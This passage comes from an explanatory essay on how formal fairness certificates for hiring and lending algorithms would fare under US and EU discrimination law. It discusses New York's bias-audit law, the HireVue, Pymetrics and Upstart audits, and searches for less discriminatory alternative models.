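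The 80% threshold may lose its official source. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines, probably the Uniform Guidelines, that help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination in hiring. If the guidelines are rescinded, certificates that cite the threshold would refer to a withdrawn screening rule, although courts could still consider the same ratio as evidence.

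The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has withdrawn a 2020 advisory on how to set up special credit programmes for underserved communities. It called the advisory outdated after its rollback of fair lending rules (Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*). Lenders now have less guidance on when they may lawfully consider a borrower's group.

None of this repeals a statute. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act includes it, so private claimants can still sue under both laws. States can act too. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender, over claims that included failing to test its underwriting model for disparate impact. The settlement requires the company to maintain a system of fair lending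 tests.

The change affects which proofs a federal agency might want. An agency that pursues only intentional discrimination now has little use for a proof that a model satisfies or fails statistical parity. A counterexample to the attribute-change test is more useful, because it shows that a protected attribute changed a decision. But an employer whose model passes the test may still have discriminated intentionally, for example by using postcodes as a substitute for race.

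### Colorado and California

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state never implemented it (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in fields such as hiring, lending, housing, education and insurance.

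Under the new law, a company must tell people when an automated system will materially influence such a decision. If the result is unfavourable, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can also ask for a human review, which the company must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must not simply default to the system's output. A fairness certificate would satisfy none of these duties, and the law does not require a bias audit. Even full compliance with the law is not a defence against a discrimination claim.

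Some of the law's provisions could still make a certificate useful. Developers have to keep records of model versions and changes for three years, which would help an investigator establish whether a certificate covers the model that made a particular decision. They also have to tell the companies that use their systems about known limitations, including circumstances in which nobody should use the system. If a verifier proves that a model fails the 80% threshold in one population, the developer arguably knows of a limitation and has to disclose it. But the law does not require developers to look for limitations, so a developer worried about the result has a reason not to run the verifier.

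The third provision divides liability for discrimination between developer and user according to fault. A developer is liable only if the user applied the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or otherwise provided for. A certificate that clearly states which population it covers could help a court decide which uses the developer intended. If a developer certified a hiring model for experienced engineers and an employer used it on school leavers, the employer would find it harder to blame the developer.

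Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 companies will usually have 60 days to correct a violation first. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, says the state plans to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". A subtle dispute about population models is therefore unlikely to be an early priority. The Chamber objects that this plan does not bind the state, and it wants more time to prepare.

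California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day and give companies a more direct reason to collect evidence of fairness. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, a business covered by the rules generally has to let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human with the authority to overturn them. The requirement does not apply to a system that only assesses ability for hiring or admission, provided it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer might offer a certificate to claim this exemption. The certificate would be relevant but not conclusive evidence that the system does not unlawfully discriminate, and it would not help show that the system works.

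In current US law, a certificate fits best under California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025. In a discrimination case, a court or agency can consider whether the employer tested for bias; how good, recent and broad the tests were; what the results were; and how the employer responded. A proof could count as one piece of evidence under these rules, but the court or agency would also weigh its weaknesses.

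### Europe: no fixed threshold

Indirect discrimination is European equality law's equivalent of disparate impact. It covers a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. European equality law has no equivalent of the 80% threshold.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, reviewed the case law and found no consistent statistical test. The EU's Court of Justice has used loose terms such as "considerably more" to describe the disparity needed to show discrimination, and courts choose which groups to compare case by case. Wachter and colleagues regard this flexibility as deliberate, and doubt that any system designer could turn it into a single automatic test. They propose that companies report a standard statistic as a starting point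 and that courts make the judgement.

Their statistic, conditional demographic disparity, compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of the people accepted, within categories that may legitimately affect the decision. Take a bank that offers small and large loans and approves men and women at equal rates for each:

| | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
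| Large loans | 30 of 100 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| All loans | 190 of 300 (63%) | 140 of 300 (47%) |

Women make up 42% of all successful applicants and 59% of unsuccessful ones, a disparity of 17 percentage points. The disparity is zero within each type of loan. A verifier could prove that the bank violates statistical parity, or that it satisfies parity for each type of loan. Which proof matters depends on whether the size of the loan justifies the difference. A court would have to decide that from evidence about the bank and its customers.

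The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes many systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Providers of these systems will have to use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and places concerned, examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. They will also have to document the metrics they used to check for discriminatory impacts. A certificate could be part of this documentation, but the Act does not specify a fairness metric that a model has to satisfy.

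The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

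Under the Act, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirement that the standard covers. If a standard set a fairness measure and a pass mark, a provider could use a proof that its model met the mark to claim legal compliance. Providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products will assess their own compliance, so there might be no outside expert to notice if the proof relied on a poor population model. A standard that required good documentation of a fairness test would avoid some of this risk.

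The amended Act also limits what data a fairness test can use. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive categories of data, which include ethnicity and health but not sex or age. A provider of a high-risk system may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. A population model generates synthetic people, so a provider may have to consider using one before using real records. But fitting an accurate model may itself require records of real people's ethnicity.

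The provider also must not let other parties access the sensitive data, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. An auditor therefore can't simply ask for a copy, and after deletion nobody can rerun the test on the same people. Cryptographic audits might help with the lack of access, if the company produces its proof before it deletes the data. The amendment extends the permission to companies that use high-risk systems and also covers other AI systems, but states that this creates no duty to look for bias.

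### What happened when New York required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 provides the best available evidence of how employers and officials treat published fairness statistics. Since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor calculates selection rates, and the ratios between them, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing it.

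When a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can differ sharply from the share the employer selects. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and women's average score is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 54% of men and 46% of women score above the median, so the correct published ratio is 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, it interviews 11.7% of the men and 8.3% of the women, and the ratio at the cut-off it actually uses is 0.70.

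Auditors can also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer whose own ratio is 0.6 might contribute its records to a combined audit with a ratio of 0.9, and a job applicant reading the summary couldn't tell that the employer's own ratio was lower. A formal certificate would have the same problem if a vendor obtained it for one population and passed it on to all its customers.

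Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A missing report could therefore mean that the employer used no such tool, had decided that its tool was exempt, or had broken the law. An outsider cannot tell which, and Wright and colleagues call this null compliance.

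When employers can choose not to publish, the published audits are also an unreliable guide to the rest. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 get ratios below 0.8. If the other 60 all publish but only five of those 40 do, about 8% of the published reports will show a ratio below 0.8, compared with 40% of all the audits, even if every report is accurate. A register of fairness proofs would have the same problem if companies could run a verifier privately and publish only the successes.

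The city's enforcement did little to fill the gap. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

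Formal verification would improve the calculation of ratios, which was the easiest part of this system to get right. A proof would not have corrected the main failures, which were in deciding which tools the law covered, choosing relevant data, publishing the results and checking who had complied.

### Audits that companies chose

A company that volunteers for an audit can present a narrow result as a broad claim. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, said an outside audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, pointed out in *Fast Company* that the audit had examined only one use, screening early-career candidates. An employer who relied on the announcement might have thought the audit covered every HireVue product.

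In the same year, Christo Wilson and colleagues described a more technical audit in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. Pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates with computer games, gave university researchers access to its source code to check whether it enforced the 80% threshold as the company claimed. The researchers concluded that it did. Of all the audits discussed here, this was the closest to a formal proof, because it tested whether the software satisfied a precise property. It had a similar limitation, in that it did not test whether performance in the games predicts performance at work, which an employer would have to show at the second step of a legal claim.

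Upstart is an American company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, reported that a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay about $3,500 more for a five-year loan through Upstart than an otherwise identical New York University graduate. Upstart then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor its lending. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

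The monitor found a disparity in approvals between Black and white applicants and searched for alternative models that would reduce it. Upstart and the monitor disagreed about whether the company should adopt an alternative that was slightly less accurate, and they reached an impasse, according to the final report. Both had access to the same model and data, so better measurement alone would not have resolved the disagreement.

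Suppose a lender's model correctly classifies 70.0% of 20,000 past borrowers, and an alternative with a smaller disparity correctly classifies 69.8%. The 95% margin of error for each figure is about 0.6 percentage points, so the monitor could reasonably treat the models as equally accurate. The lender could reply that, if the difference is real, the alternative will make wrong decisions on about another $2 million of every $1 billion in loans. Statistics can narrow the uncertainty about the difference, but somebody still has to decide how much accuracy a lender must give up to reduce disparity.

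### Searching every model in a class

Formal methods are more promising for the third step of a disparate-impact claim, where the claimant must identify a less discriminatory alternative. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that can either find a less discriminatory model or prove that none exists within a stated class, and applies it to linear classifiers.

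The method can, for instance, minimise the gap between two groups' false negative rates, where a false negative is a good borrower whom the lender refuses. The user limits the overall error rates so that the alternative still meets the lender's business needs:

minimise |FNR_a − FNR_b|, subject to FNR ≤ α and FPR ≤ β

Here α and β can be the error rates of the lender's current model. An optimisation program searches the possible weights by dividing them into regions and ruling out those that cannot contain a better model. It tracks the smallest gap it has found and a lower bound on the gap for any remaining model.

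Suppose the lender's current model has a gap of 12 percentage points. If the search finds a model with a gap of seven points, the claimant has an alternative to present, and both sides can test it directly without having to trust the search. If the search finds nothing better and the lower bound rises to 11 points, the lender has proof that no model in the class would reduce the gap by more than one point, which an ordinary search can't provide.

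Gillis and colleagues tested the method on consumer finance data and found cases where a lender could have reduced the disparity without using a worse model. The method is therefore useful to claimants and regulators as well as to lenders who want to defend their existing models.

The proof of absence is narrower than it may sound in court, because it covers only one class of models, one set of features, one data set and one pair of error limits. A decision tree might do better, and so might a linear model that also used borrowers' rent payment records. A lender could also choose error limits so strict that almost no alternative would meet them, and then correctly prove that none does.

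Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) explain in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* why such choices can't be avoided. If people compare models only on past records, a claimant can use hindsight to write an alternative. For the earlier lender with 1,200 applicants in each group, a rule could list the 900 people who went on to repay and approve only them. It would make no errors, and so have no gap in error rates, but it would be useless for the next applicant. An alternative therefore has to work on data that wasn't used to choose it.

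Laufer and colleagues conclude that, even with fresh data, the law can't define a less discriminatory alternative by formula alone. It also needs a standard of reasonableness, for example about how much effort a company should put into searching. They show that the search can be computationally hard, but consider this a weak obstacle in practice. A company therefore can't refuse to search just because a perfect search would take too long.

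The two papers are compatible if a court treats an exhaustive search as evidence that a company made a reasonable effort. The company would have to justify the class of models it searched and the error limits it set, and test the result on new applicants. A claimant could respond with a working model from outside that class, which would disprove the claim that no alternative exists but would not invalidate the proof.

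### Proofs of unfairness as evidence

A proof that a model fails a fairness test is often easier to use than a proof that it passes, because a claimant needs only one disparity that matters, while an employer has to rule out many to show that it does not discriminate.

A proof of unfairness is stronger evidence when it concerns real people. Fairify's example of an 89-year-old husband and wife would not help a claimant much, but an investigator could start from the records of people the employer rejected and use the verifier to test whether changing only their sex would change the decision. For a group disparity, a proof on a population model could show a regulator where to look and justify a request for the company's records. The regulator would then have to check those records to see whether the disparity occurs among actual applicants.

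A company's failed attempts to prove a model fair could become evidence against the company, especially if it knew about a disparity and did nothing. This makes voluntary verification risky. Legal protection for companies that test their models and promptly correct the problems they find would reduce the risk, but it would have to cover only the period of correction. Otherwise, a company could use a certificate to protect a model it had already proved unfair.

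### What a certificate would have to disclose

A certificate that gives only the word "fair" invites its reader to supply the missing details. The following disclosures would prevent most of the misunderstandings described so far:

| Disclosure | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The model version, the cut-off in use and any human step that follows | A tool recommends equal shares of two groups, but officials follow it unevenly and the final ratio is 0.71 |
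| Rates for each group and combination of groups, with the number of people behind them | A lender passes by race and by sex while refusing every Black woman |
| The outcome that counts as correct, and the reason for choosing it | A health model predicts costs accurately and misses sick patients |
| The source, date and place of the population, and who is missing from it | The ratio is 0.86 among women who apply and 0.75 among those who might |
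| How far the main assumptions can change before the verdict does | A 14-month error in average experience reverses the result |
| The kind of guarantee, any approximation of the model, and the share of cases left unsettled | A reader takes a proof for a rounded or pruned model as covering the original |
| Any use of protected attributes, in training or in decisions | A lender equalises selection rates with separate cut-offs that the law may forbid |
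| The alternatives considered, with the class of models and the accuracy limits | A lender proves that no better linear model exists and claims that no better model exists |
| Every test the company ran, and when it chose the measure and tolerance | A company runs ten tests and publishes the one it passed |

The last item is the hardest to enforce, because a company can run tests without telling anyone. It could register the measure, groups, tolerance and population, and a cryptographic commitment to the model, before the first run, as medical researchers register trials. It could still test privately before registering, so the final test would need fresh data.

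The disclosures also have to suit the people who will read them. Colorado's legislature gave the state's department of law $46,190 to implement its new law in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the work would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little extra staff, the department is unlikely to dispute a Wasserstein distance or rerun a verifier, but it could compare a stated average with an employer's records.

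For the job-offer program, a useful summary might read as follows:

Version 1 of the program offers a job to anyone who attended a top-five college or has more than five years' experience. The program does not use applicants' sex. In the assumed population, which is invented and does not describe any employer's applicants, men average 15 years' experience and women 10. Offers go to 97.8% of men and 84.5% of women, a ratio of 0.86. The ratio falls below 0.8 if women average less than about 8.8 years. Nobody has tested whether the criteria predict good work, or searched for an alternative with a smaller disparity.

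An official who read this would know which records to request first. They would also see that the employer had not yet addressed the second or third step of a disparate-impact claim, which the words "certified fair" would have hidden.
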